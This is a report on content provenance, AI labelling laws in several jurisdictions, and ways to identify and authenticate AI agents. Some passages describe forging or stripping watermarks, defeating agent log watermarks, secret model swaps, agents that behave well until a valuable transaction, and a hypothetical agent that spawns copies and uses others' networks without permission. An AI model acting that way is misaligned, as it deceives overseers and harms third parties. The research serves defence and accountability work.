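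A second layer can also expose a false or incomplete manifest, but only if it contains independent evidence. In Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, the generator's watermark contradicted the later signature. If the same dishonest person controls both marks, the marks can agree and still be false. If the picture came from an open model that added no watermark, checking for both marks is no better at catching a false camera manifest than checking the manifest alone.

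All these checks also depend on services that attackers can overload. Young and colleagues warn that this could happen just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign, when readers would most need the results. They expect sophisticated attackers, including governments and organised criminals, to be able to remove or undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

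## Who has a reason to take part

Defences against removal and forgery matter only if people apply marks. The usual argument about incentives favours certification. A news agency that sells genuine photographs earns more if its customers trust them, so it has a reason to pay for cameras that sign their images. Someone who posts a generated picture rarely gains from labelling it, and may lose attention or trust. On this argument, people will certify genuine material voluntarily but will have to be made to label synthetic material by law.

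The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues and by Altay and Gilardi support the premise that a label can disadvantage the person whose post carries it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports the view of Walter Pasquarelli, of the University of Cambridge, that engagement with media drops significantly once people know AI made it.

Labelling a generated picture mostly benefits people other than the person who posts it. Readers avoid a mistake, and photographers may gain a little because their unlabelled pictures look more credible. Since the poster gets none of these benefits, too few people will label voluntarily, even if labels do more good than harm overall. Economists call such an effect on others an externality, a standard reason for a legal duty.

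### Certificates pay only if someone checks them

The earlier collection of 1,000 images, of which 30% are synthetic, can show how much a photographer gains by certifying a picture. No synthetic image in it has a certificate, so a viewer who sees one can lower the chance that the picture is synthetic to zero. If only a share q of viewers see the certificate, the average gain is:

gain = q × P(synthetic | no certificate)

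When 5% of genuine images have certificates, an uncertified image has a 31% chance of being synthetic. If 2% of viewers see the certificate, a photographer who certifies a genuine image raises viewers' confidence that it is genuine by an average of 0.6 percentage points. When 80% of genuine images have certificates, an uncertified image has a 68% chance of being synthetic. If half of viewers see the certificate, the photographer's average gain is then 34 points, more than 50 times as much.

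The first publishers to join pay the full cost of signing their pictures but gain very little. Later ones gain more, and eventually unsigned pictures start to look suspicious, which puts pressure on honest publishers who haven't joined. Economists call this process unravelling. It could make certification spread without a law, but the pressure to join is weakest at the start.

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported in June 2025 that many camera manufacturers were waiting for news publications to adopt C2PA, while the publications were waiting for the manufacturers. Its writer had spoken to every camera manufacturer about the system over the previous year.

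Certification can start more easily where the recipient can insist on it. An insurer could accept only signed photographs of a damaged car, and a picture desk could require them from freelancers. Neither would need the public to understand credentials first. Young and colleagues see similar uses for provenance in fraud prevention and risk management.

Forgers also have a reason to take part in voluntary certification, because they too want people to believe them. Certification separates honest publishers from dishonest ones only if a false certificate is much harder to get than a true one. The Nikon Z6III camera did not meet this condition, because it made both kinds easy to get.

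### Why AI companies mark their output anyway

Synthetic content can be labelled voluntarily because the company that runs the generator decides whether to add a label, while most of the drawbacks fall on the user who posts the picture. Google began watermarking images in 2023, before European or Californian law required it.

An invisible watermark has little downside for the company, because viewers don't notice it unless a platform turns it into a label. The company can use it to investigate abuse and to keep its own output out of the training data for later models. Governments were also pressing companies to mark their output in 2023, and companies may have preferred to commit voluntarily rather than be required to by law.

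Companies had more to lose by marking text. People often present a chatbot's writing as their own, and they may switch to a rival that leaves no mark. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't.

Google has watermarked text since 2024, but Anthropic announced its own watermark only in August 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Critics complained that the watermark would make Claude's writing worse, an objection that the drafters of the EU's rules rejected. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Google's watermark had received far less public attention.

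A law that binds every competitor makes it less risky for any one of them to add a mark. But even if every company obeys it, the law will have little effect on determined deceivers, because they can move to open-weight models.

### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems under their own names, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar, is exempt.

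Article 50(4) puts a separate duty on deployers, who use AI systems professionally. A private individual who posts a deepfake for fun is not a deployer. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes and about AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50(1) concerns people who interact directly with an AI system.

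These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking, a deadline that has now passed (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

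According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the duty to mark output doesn't cover anything people made available before 2 August. Years of unmarked pictures will therefore stay in circulation, and people will be able to infer little from a missing mark on any picture that might be from before that date.

Article 50 does not exempt open-source developers, but Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* that it covers AI systems, such as apps and web tools, and not the models behind them. A developer who publishes only a model therefore has no duty to mark anything, while someone who builds a public app on that model does, even if the app is free. A person who downloads the model and runs it at home may never use a product that has to include watermarking.

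### The Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't tell providers which marking technique to use. Six independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 and later judged adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out its main requirements for providers:

- They must use at least two layers of marking if no single technique is good enough by itself, which is the usual case. The metadata must have a digital signature and a time-stamp.
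- One layer is enough for plain text, which can't hold metadata, and for AI built into a closed physical product.
- They must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.
- They must offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and authorities get free access without volume limits.
- They must make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027.

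The 200-token threshold is close to the shortest length at which text watermarks work. At that length OpenAI's detector still missed many marked passages, so a provider can follow the Code and still produce text that its own detector misses. Most social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so they fall below the threshold and need no watermark.

The interoperability requirement is meant to help a reader who finds an unfamiliar picture and doesn't know which company's detector to try. Providers can meet it by adopting a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, marking the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that names the detector, running a shared detector through a consortium, or using another method that works equally well.

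None of this shows how well the marks work. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that Article 50 requires neither tests under a shared protocol nor independent audits. Providers may also control the only tools that can read their marks. The paper warns that watermarking could become "a compliance ritual", and providers have little reason to publish results that make their own watermarks look weak.

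Enforcement is also at an early stage. On 2 December 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported that Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU to be fully set up. The detailed EU standards for marking and interoperable detection were still being prepared.

The Commission has made signing the Code attractive. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply anywhere in the EU. Other companies have to justify their own methods, may have to compare them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, 219 had signed the section on visible labels, and some had signed both.

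The signatories for marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Amazon or Adobe. These companies are still subject to the law, and they can mark their output without signing. Adobe, for example, led the Content Authenticity Initiative long before the Code existed.

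Article 50 is less helpful to people scrolling through social media. It doesn't require platforms to look for marks in users' posts, so viewers may see no sign that a picture is synthetic even when the AI provider has complied fully. Pasquarelli noted that AI providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

### California backs both strategies

California's AI Transparency Act places duties on platforms and also covers cameras, so it supports certification as well as labelling. The parts that support certification have not yet taken effect.

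| Who | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it | 2 August 2026, extended to smaller providers on 30 September |
| Websites that offer AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
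| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show users what it says about AI or a camera, and avoid removing it | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and audio recorders | Embed a disclosure of origin by default | Devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 |

The first duty changed only weeks after it took effect. A law called SB 1000 removed the exemption for systems with no more than a million monthly users and ended the requirement to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). One reason the legislature gives for concern about visible labels is that conflicts between visible and hidden information damage trust (text of SB 1000, CalMatters, 2026).

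The hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also state whether the system created the content or altered it, which would help the photographer who used AI to remove a lamppost. Cropping, sharpening and colour changes don't count as alterations for this purpose. The disclosure duty doesn't cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) noted the same of the earlier version.

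A hidden disclosure has almost no downside for the user until a platform displays it. Large platforms will have to display such disclosures from January 2027 under the version of the law in AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026). They must let users see whether the provenance data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device. They must also let users inspect the data, and must not knowingly strip it from a file if keeping it is technically feasible.

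These duties on platforms and device makers could break the deadlock over certification. In the formula for the photographer's gain, the duty on platforms raises q, the share of viewers who see a certificate, and the duty on device makers raises coverage. Camera makers would no longer have to wait for publishers, and publishers would know their signatures would reach readers.

However, the platform duty doesn't cover provenance data that neither comply nor interoperate with a widely adopted standard. A platform would have to read a C2PA manifest, but it could probably ignore a company's proprietary watermark unless the watermark led to a standard manifest. So a screenshot of a generated picture might appear without a label even if its watermark was intact.

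The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires device makers to provide a disclosure that gives the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date of the recording, though users can turn it off. The bill requires compliance with widely adopted standards where technically feasible, but it doesn't specify how well the device must protect its signing key. A cheap phone and a phone with secure hardware could therefore both satisfy the law while offering very different evidence.

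The law also has a rule aimed at open-weight tools. From January 2027, a website may not knowingly offer for download a system that doesn't add the disclosure. This should make unmarked generators harder to find, but it can't stop a user from disabling the disclosure after downloading a system that adds it. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosure, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The provider doesn't have to monitor licensees.

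The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a company's failure as a single continuing violation, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, far below the European maximum for a large company. The total could be much higher if the court counted each unmarked picture. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue.

### China, India and South Korea

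China's rules put more of the work on platforms. Under measures in force since 1 September 2025, AI services must add visible labels to synthetic content that could mislead people and a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata. If the hidden label is missing, they mark the content as possibly synthetic when the uploader declares that AI made it, and as suspected synthetic when there is no declaration but they detect signs of AI. Combining labelling with detection means that platforms may still label a deceiver's content after the metadata has been removed, but they may also label an honest photographer's work by mistake.

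India adopted a similar division of labour in rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that create synthetic audio and visual content must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places the duty to label AI output mainly on companies that provide AI products and services. They must disclose that output comes from generative AI, and must do so clearly for realistic deepfakes. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, which can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The disclosure rules in all three countries cover synthetic content, and none requires cameras to sign genuine recordings.

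### How far each strategy has spread

Voluntary labelling left large gaps. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. The audit appeared in 2025, before Article 50 applied, so it shows what companies did without being required to. It counted generators, not images, and a few popular generators produce a large share of all AI images. The share of images that are marked could therefore be much higher than 38% if those generators mark their output, or lower if they don't.

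Labelling has reached a very large number of files, including Google's 180 billion images and videos if a mark that only software can read counts as a label.

Far fewer of these marks reached viewers. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded just over 500 AI-generated posts to five large platforms, and only about 30% of them received an AI label. The platforms sometimes failed to label content made with their own companies' tools. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file had Content Credentials, but only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. It put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

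These tests are more than a year old, and the *Post* used a single video, but they expose a weakness that a law on AI providers cannot fix. The generator had marked the video correctly, yet viewers on seven platforms learned nothing from the mark.

Certification has spread more slowly, and its coverage is harder to measure. In mid-2025, a PetaPixel writer used a browser extension that displays Content Credentials for two weeks and concluded that "basically no photos published online" carried them. This was one journalist's impression, and some websites may have stripped credentials that cameras had added.

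Device makers have since made some progress. Google's Pixel 10 adds Content Credentials by default to photographs taken with its camera. The default matters because few people will look for a setting they have never heard of. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes the phone as a sign that provenance has reached large numbers of consumers. The initiative also reports more than 6,000 members, but membership is a poor measure of adoption because members don't have to sign any photographs.

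Other devices leave more to the user or the manufacturer. Sony photographers need a licence or a certificate, and Nikon's service is still suspended. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones used the C2PA format only for pictures with AI edits and left ordinary photographs unsigned. PetaPixel called this backward, arguing that if all genuine pictures were signed, people could distrust the rest and wouldn't need AI labels. That would work only if nearly all genuine pictures were signed, and it would lead people to distrust genuine pictures from witnesses with older phones.

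Labelling has clearly spread further than certification, contrary to the simple incentive argument. Much of this growth came before the European and Californian duties took effect, so legal requirements are only part of the reason. A handful of companies run the most popular generators, and each can mark billions of files by changing the software in its own data centres. Certification depends on separate decisions by many camera makers, photographers, newsrooms and platforms, and often on people buying new equipment. The law has widened labelling's lead, since Europe, China, India and South Korea all require labels, while California's duty on cameras is more than a year away.

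That duty could put the disclosure on many more pictures, because phones take far more of them than professional cameras do and the disclosure will be on by default. Manufacturers are unlikely to make a separate phone for California, so buyers elsewhere would probably get the feature too. But people keep phones for years, and most of those in use in early 2028 will have been made before the requirement took effect.

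## What has to be identified when an AI agent acts

Cameras and image generators can mark a file, and anyone who later has the file can look for the mark. When an AI agent sends a message, changes a booking or pays for something, it may leave no file behind, and what remains is usually an entry in another company's records. People checking a photograph mainly want to know where it came from, but people checking an agent's action may also need to know who can stop it, undo it or pay for the damage.

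Suppose a traveller asks her AI assistant for a flight to San José, the capital of Costa Rica. The assistant starts a second agent, run by a different company, to find and buy the ticket, but gives the destination only as "San Jose". The second agent buys a ticket to San Jose, California. The airline records a passenger name, a card payment and a request from a computer in a data centre.

### Five answers to "who did it?"

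The airline could name any of the following as the source of the booking:

- **The model:** the trained weights behind the booking agent's decisions.
- **The software product:** the model together with its instructions, tools and settings, under a name and version number.
- **The running instance:** the one copy of the product that handled this booking.
- **The operator:** the company that ran the booking agent.
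- **The principal:** the traveller, on whose behalf both agents acted.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) draw similar distinctions and warn that confusing the levels leads to mismatched solutions. Two companies can give the same model different instructions and get different behaviour from it. One product may run as thousands of instances at once. A malicious web page can also redirect an agent through instructions hidden in its text, without changing the model. Knowing the model's name therefore does little to explain a particular booking.

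The right answer depends on what someone wants to do about the mistake.

| Task | What to identify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block further bookings | The instance if one copy is faulty, the product if all copies are, or the operator if it keeps starting new ones | Blocking the model would shut out every other product that uses it |
| Refund the ticket | The principal and the payment account | The money should go back to whoever paid, whichever software placed the order |
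| Repair the fault | The product version, the model and the logs of both instances | Engineers need to find the step at which "Costa Rica" disappeared |
| Assign liability | The operators, the principal and what each of them authorised | Software has no legal standing and cannot pay damages |

Here the assistant left out the country, so replacing the booking agent's model would not fix the error. Liability is less clear. The assistant's operator could be at fault for the incomplete instructions, and the booking agent's operator for software that didn't check which San Jose the traveller meant. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so a court would have to apply the ordinary law of contract, agency and negligence.

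Many companies' records don't separate these levels. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret codes that programs send to access a service. If the booking agent's operator uses one key for every instance of the agent, the airline can't block one instance without blocking the rest.

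An agent can keep the same cryptographic key after its model has been replaced. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers an agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model for a malicious one. The paper proposes separately checking a hash of the model, the agent's behaviour over time, its key and the human who delegated authority to it. A swap should then appear as a mismatch between the registered model and the measured behaviour. But a new model that behaved normally until a valuable transaction could probably pass this check.

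An identifier for an agent has three functions. It lets the airline verify whom it is dealing with before the sale, lets investigators attribute the booking to a particular agent afterwards, and lets the operator or the airline stop a malfunctioning agent while leaving others running. A reliable name in a log may be enough for attribution, but stopping the agent also requires a working link from that name to a running program or to the credentials it uses.

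### Counting agents that copy and split

It may be unclear how many agents there are to identify. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using other people's connections without permission, including a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, and none of the companies' systems accepts responsibility for the decision.

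Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity divides the AI systems themselves into separate agents, each with stable and coherent goals. They give six reasons why thick identity is difficult:

- Copies of one agent can work as a swarm, which might count as one agent or many.
- Models from different companies can cooperate so closely that company boundaries mean little.
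- An operator can replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory bit by bit until nothing of the original is left.
- Some instances exist only for a single task, while others run for years.
- An operator can copy the weights alone, or the instructions and the conversation too, and it is unclear which copy continues the original.
- Outsiders have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two agents with different goals may behave alike.

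Thin identity would be enough for the traveller, because she wants her money back from a company. Arbel and colleagues argue that it won't always be enough. The responsible human may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have taken reasonable care and still been unable to supervise every decision. They compare holding only humans liable to a legal system that could punish an employer for an employee's murders but never the employee. They think the law should be able to penalise AI agents directly by taking away money and computing power that the agents need for their goals.

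Such a penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for everything Betty does and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to behave better. If the twins share all their goals, punishing one achieves little while the other keeps pursuing them.

### Resting responsibility on keys

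Arbel and colleagues avoid the need to count agents by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would list its owners. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key and issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. The law would treat anything done with these credentials as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not escape responsibility by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority.

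If an A-corp had run the booking agent, it would have provided thin identity, because the traveller could sue it without knowing which instance bought the ticket or whether that instance still existed. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from the A-corp's property. An AI manager that gave powerful keys to agents with other goals would risk losing the A-corp's money and computing power. Badly run A-corps would fail, and the survivors would act as coherent units that respond to fines and lawsuits.

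The argument for thin identity is stronger, since companies and access tokens already work much this way. The argument for thick identity is a prediction about institutions that don't exist yet. It also requires AI managers to recognise which other agents share their goals, but the difficulty of observing goals is one of the six obstacles the A-corp is meant to overcome.

Arbel and colleagues respond to three other objections. The first is that fines can't deter software that has no feelings. They reply that deterrence only requires an agent to change its behaviour when the costs of its options change. The second is that an AI system might behave well until it has gathered enough resources to do serious harm. They reply that an A-corp's assets would at least be visible and open to confiscation. That helps only if the authorities act in time. The third is that A-corps could leave AI systems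 in control of much of the economy. They reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

Because the A-corp's owners have limited liability, the traveller could win her case and collect nothing if the A-corp has no money. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital, but such a lawsuit would cost far more than a plane ticket. A rule that attributes every use of a key to the A-corp could also make it liable for purchases made with a stolen key.

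Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough either, because accident victims don't choose which agent harms them, deceptive agents can claim a false affiliation, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and businesses to check the registration.

### Labelling and certification for agents

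Requiring agents to declare that they are machines is the direct counterpart of labelling synthetic content. The airline would know that software was making the booking and could ask for extra confirmation. The declaration alone wouldn't reveal who had sent the software or who would pay for a mistake. If most agents declared themselves, the airline might also mistake an undeclared agent for a human customer, just as viewers may mistake an unlabelled synthetic picture for a photograph.

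Certifying authentic content is harder to extend to AI agents, because every agent's action is machine-made and "authentic" can no longer mean that a camera recorded it. The strategy can instead certify accountable agents or certify humans. Certifying accountable agents means proving that an identifiable operator or principal is responsible for the software. Certifying humans means giving people a way to prove they are human, such as a personhood credential, so that a website can treat everyone else as a possible machine. An uncertified agent may still be honest, and a visitor without proof of personhood may still be human, just as an uncertified photograph may be authentic.

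The airline would benefit most from certified agents, because it wants to sell tickets and needs someone to hold responsible when a sale goes wrong. A forum that wants conversations between people would benefit more from certified humans. Requiring proof of personhood at the airline's checkout would defeat the traveller's purpose, since she used an agent to avoid making the booking herself.

### Little room for a watermark

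An agent's prose can carry the same watermark as any other generated text. A 200-token email from the assistant to the traveller's hotel is about long enough for a useful detection test. But a payment has a recipient, an amount, a currency and an account, and changing any of these to embed a watermark would make the payment wrong. A flight request is also mostly names, dates and airport codes, so its entropy is close to zero once the agent has chosen the flight.

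Even when a model plans an action in words, the words may not reach the recipient. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about someone who bookmarks a post and gives it a travel hashtag. The agent's software reduces the sentence to two commands, bookmark and tag, which removes most of the words that could have held a watermark. An operator can still attach an identifier or a signature to a command, but that is signed metadata, not a watermark.

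An agent often has more freedom in how it carries out a task than in the final command. The booking agent might check baggage rules before or after comparing fares. A behavioural watermark hides a signal in such choices. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one method, AgentWM, that makes an agent favour certain sequences of tool use over others with the same result.

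AgentMark gets the probability of each possible next step from the model, then uses a secret key to choose among the steps without changing those probabilities. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this stored about 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step. In ToolBench, which tests how agents select and use software tools, it stored 0.49 bits per step and 4.93 bits per task. At that rate, an agent would need about 28 tasks to store the 136 bits that Google's SynthID-O can store in one small picture.

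Strengthening the signal can make the agent perform worse. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of the green-list method, which favours some steps over others. It lowered the success rate on one set of ALFWorld tasks from 89.5% to 78.8%, because small changes in early decisions affected everything that followed. AgentMark's success rate was 89.3%. However, when the researchers reworded the agent's record of its observations, a detector recovered the hidden bits at only about 17% of the marked steps.

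### Watermarks as evidence in a dispute

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a case much like the wrong flight, in which a company disputes a purchase that its shopping agent supposedly made. The paper's method, AgentAnchor, hides one of 256 operator identifiers in the agent's choices. The checker needs the secret key, a log of the agent's steps, and the probabilities from which the agent chose each step.

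With a single log, AgentAnchor identified the right operator in 42 of 50 ALFWorld tasks but only 13 of 30 tasks in a simulated online shop. The shopping agent wrote its search queries without using the key, so those steps carried no mark and many logs had too few usable steps. With logs combined in groups of five, AgentAnchor identified the operator of every group. It never identified the wrong operator in these tests, which used unedited logs. But the traveller has only one disputed booking, and the airline's ordinary records would not contain the agent's probabilities.

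Anyone who controls the log can also damage the evidence. After the researchers deleted 30% of the steps, AgentAnchor could not identify the operator from any single ALFWorld log, although it still identified eight of the ten groups. Renaming the actions or removing the agent's session identifier defeated it even with groups of five.

A forged watermark could do more harm than a missing one, because it could get an honest company blamed for a fraudulent purchase. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attacker who studied 200 marked logs and imitated their pattern in logs from unmarked agents. AgentAnchor attributed 25 of 50 forged logs to the innocent operator when they reused session identifiers the attacker had already seen, and none when the identifiers were new. The method therefore depends on someone trustworthy issuing a new identifier for every session. If the airline or a marketplace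 already does that, it could also record the operator's name at the same time.

Another kind of mark helps developers find out whether a company is secretly reselling their agent. *LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that a company offers under its own name. The developer sends the suspect service a request in which ordinary details, such as the date and budget, conceal an authentication code. The agent's software recognises the code and carries out a marked series of steps. All other requests follow the normal route, so the mark doesn't make the agent worse at its job, but a traveller's booking would carry no mark.

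### Recognising agents by how they browse

A website can try to recognise an agent from its pattern of behaviour and technical details, without help from the agent's operator. Researchers call this fingerprinting too, but it is closer to deepfake detection than to provenance.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or use a forum. They sent seven AI browsing agents there 1,000 times each and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. Some agents pasted text where people would type it, and some jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, caught only one.

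*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that combines browsing behaviour with the timing and technical details of each connection. It told six agents apart from one another, from humans and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. With only three requests to go on, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was just over 60%. A website that has to decide quickly will therefore make many more mistakes than one that can watch a whole visit.

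Both teams tested a small number of agents on websites they had built themselves. Developers could make their agents move the pointer and type more like people, and an agent that books through a direct connection to the airline's software produces no pointer movements to analyse. Even a perfect result would identify only the product, which thousands of travellers might use and, if it is open-source, many operators might run.

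### Refusing an action before it takes effect

An airline can check an AI agent's request before issuing a ticket, whereas a photograph may already have misled people by the time someone checks it. The airline can hold the booking, demand a credential, ask the traveller to confirm it or turn the agent away. Because an agent that is turned away cannot buy the ticket, operators have a stronger reason to identify their agents than publishers have to certify photographs, which can still reach readers unsigned.

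The check has to be quick. AgentAnchor works from the log of a finished task, and preferably from the logs of five, so it can help in a later dispute but not at the checkout. Fingerprinting improves as a visit goes on, but an agent with a direct connection may need only one or two requests to complete a purchase. A credential, by contrast, can arrive with the request.

Refusing every agent without a credential would also shut out honest ones, and a website that relied on fingerprints would sometimes turn away human visitors. Identification alone would not have prevented the wrong booking either. The booking agent could have proved who its operator was, whom it was acting for and how much it was allowed to spend, and still have asked for a ticket to California. To catch the mistake, the airline would have needed an authorisation that named Costa Rica, or would have had to ask the traveller.

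## Certifying agents through signatures and delegated authority

When a booking agent contacts an airline, its operator can sign each request, and the traveller can sign a statement of what she wants the agent to buy. The airline then doesn't have to guess who sent the agent from how it moves the pointer. Some operators already sign requests using the Web Bot Auth protocol. Methods for proving the traveller's permission are newer and less settled.

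### How Web Bot Auth works

A browser or an agent opens a page or submits a booking by sending the website a request. The request has headers with technical information and may have a body with data such as the passenger's name. One header, the user agent, names the software, but any program can copy another program's name. Websites also look at the sender's IP address, which is weak evidence of identity when many agents run on computers from the same cloud companies.

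Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols, is developing it from a draft by an engineer at Cloudflare and another at Google. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe these steps:

1. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key in a list at a fixed address on its own domain.
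2. The agent signs chosen parts of its request with the secret key.
3. The agent adds three header fields. `Signature-Agent` tells the website where to find the operator's public keys. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, the times of signing and expiry, and which key the agent used. `Signature` contains the signature.
4. The website fetches the list of keys and keeps a copy for later requests.
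5. The website finds the right key in the list, verifies the signature and checks that it hasn't expired.

A company that handles traffic for the website, such as Cloudflare, can check the request instead. If the checker can't reach the list of keys, the request is "unverified" rather than "invalid". Meunier and Major advise websites to treat an unverified request as one signal among several.

The address of the key list identifies the operator, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation. The checker must look for the key only in the list at the address given in the request. If it searched every key it had stored, an attacker could sign with his own key while giving an honest operator's address, and the honest operator would get the blame.

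### What the signature covers

The draft requires a signature to cover little more than the website's domain and the operator's address. A signature that covers only the required minimum works for any page and any action on that website until it expires. Someone who copied it from a request for the airline's timetable could attach it to an order for a ticket.

An operator can prevent this by also signing the page address and the type of request. The flight and the passenger's name are usually in the request body, which the signature covers only if the agent adds and signs a hash of it. Meunier and Major make the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. It is essential for a ticket purchase, since otherwise someone could change the destination without invalidating the signature.

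Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether someone has used the same signature before.

The protocol has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key has been stolen can only remove it from the published list, and each website keeps accepting the key until its own copy of the list expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only remedy that acts faster. But short lifetimes stop only the reuse of copied signatures, and a thief who has the key can keep making new ones.

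A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the named address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. C2PA has a trust list of certificate issuers, but Web Bot Auth has no equivalent, so anyone with a domain can publish a key, misbehave and start again under another domain. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't show that an AI model is involved. The airline has little reason to care whether one is, as long as someone takes responsibility for the purchase.

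Two services can sign the same request. In the draft's example, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which signs it again and sends it to the website. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that either the agent or Alice had authorised the browser to act for her. The draft leaves delegation to other standards.

### Proving what the traveller allowed

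A delegation credential is a signed statement of what a principal has allowed an agent to do, within what limits and until when. Most proposals for such credentials build on OAuth, the system through which a user can, for example, let an app read their calendar. The user logs in to the service that holds the calendar and approves a list of permissions. The service gives the app a token that covers only those permissions and expires after a time.

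*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), warns that an agent's actions are often indistinguishable from its user's. If an agent logs in with the traveller's password, the airline's records will show only the traveller. The paper recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which identify the agent separately from the person it represents. The airline could then block the agent without closing the traveller's account.

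Delegated authority is harder to verify when the traveller's assistant passes the task to a second agent. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no standard way to verify a longer chain. In a sound chain, each step can narrow the permission but not widen it. If the traveller allows $600, the assistant can let the booking agent spend $500, but not $700.

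Cryptography can enforce this rule once someone has turned a request in ordinary language into specific limits. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that some systems rely on a language model to choose the permissions. If the model mistook one San José for the other, the permission would cover the wrong city but still carry a valid signature.

### Signed payment mandates

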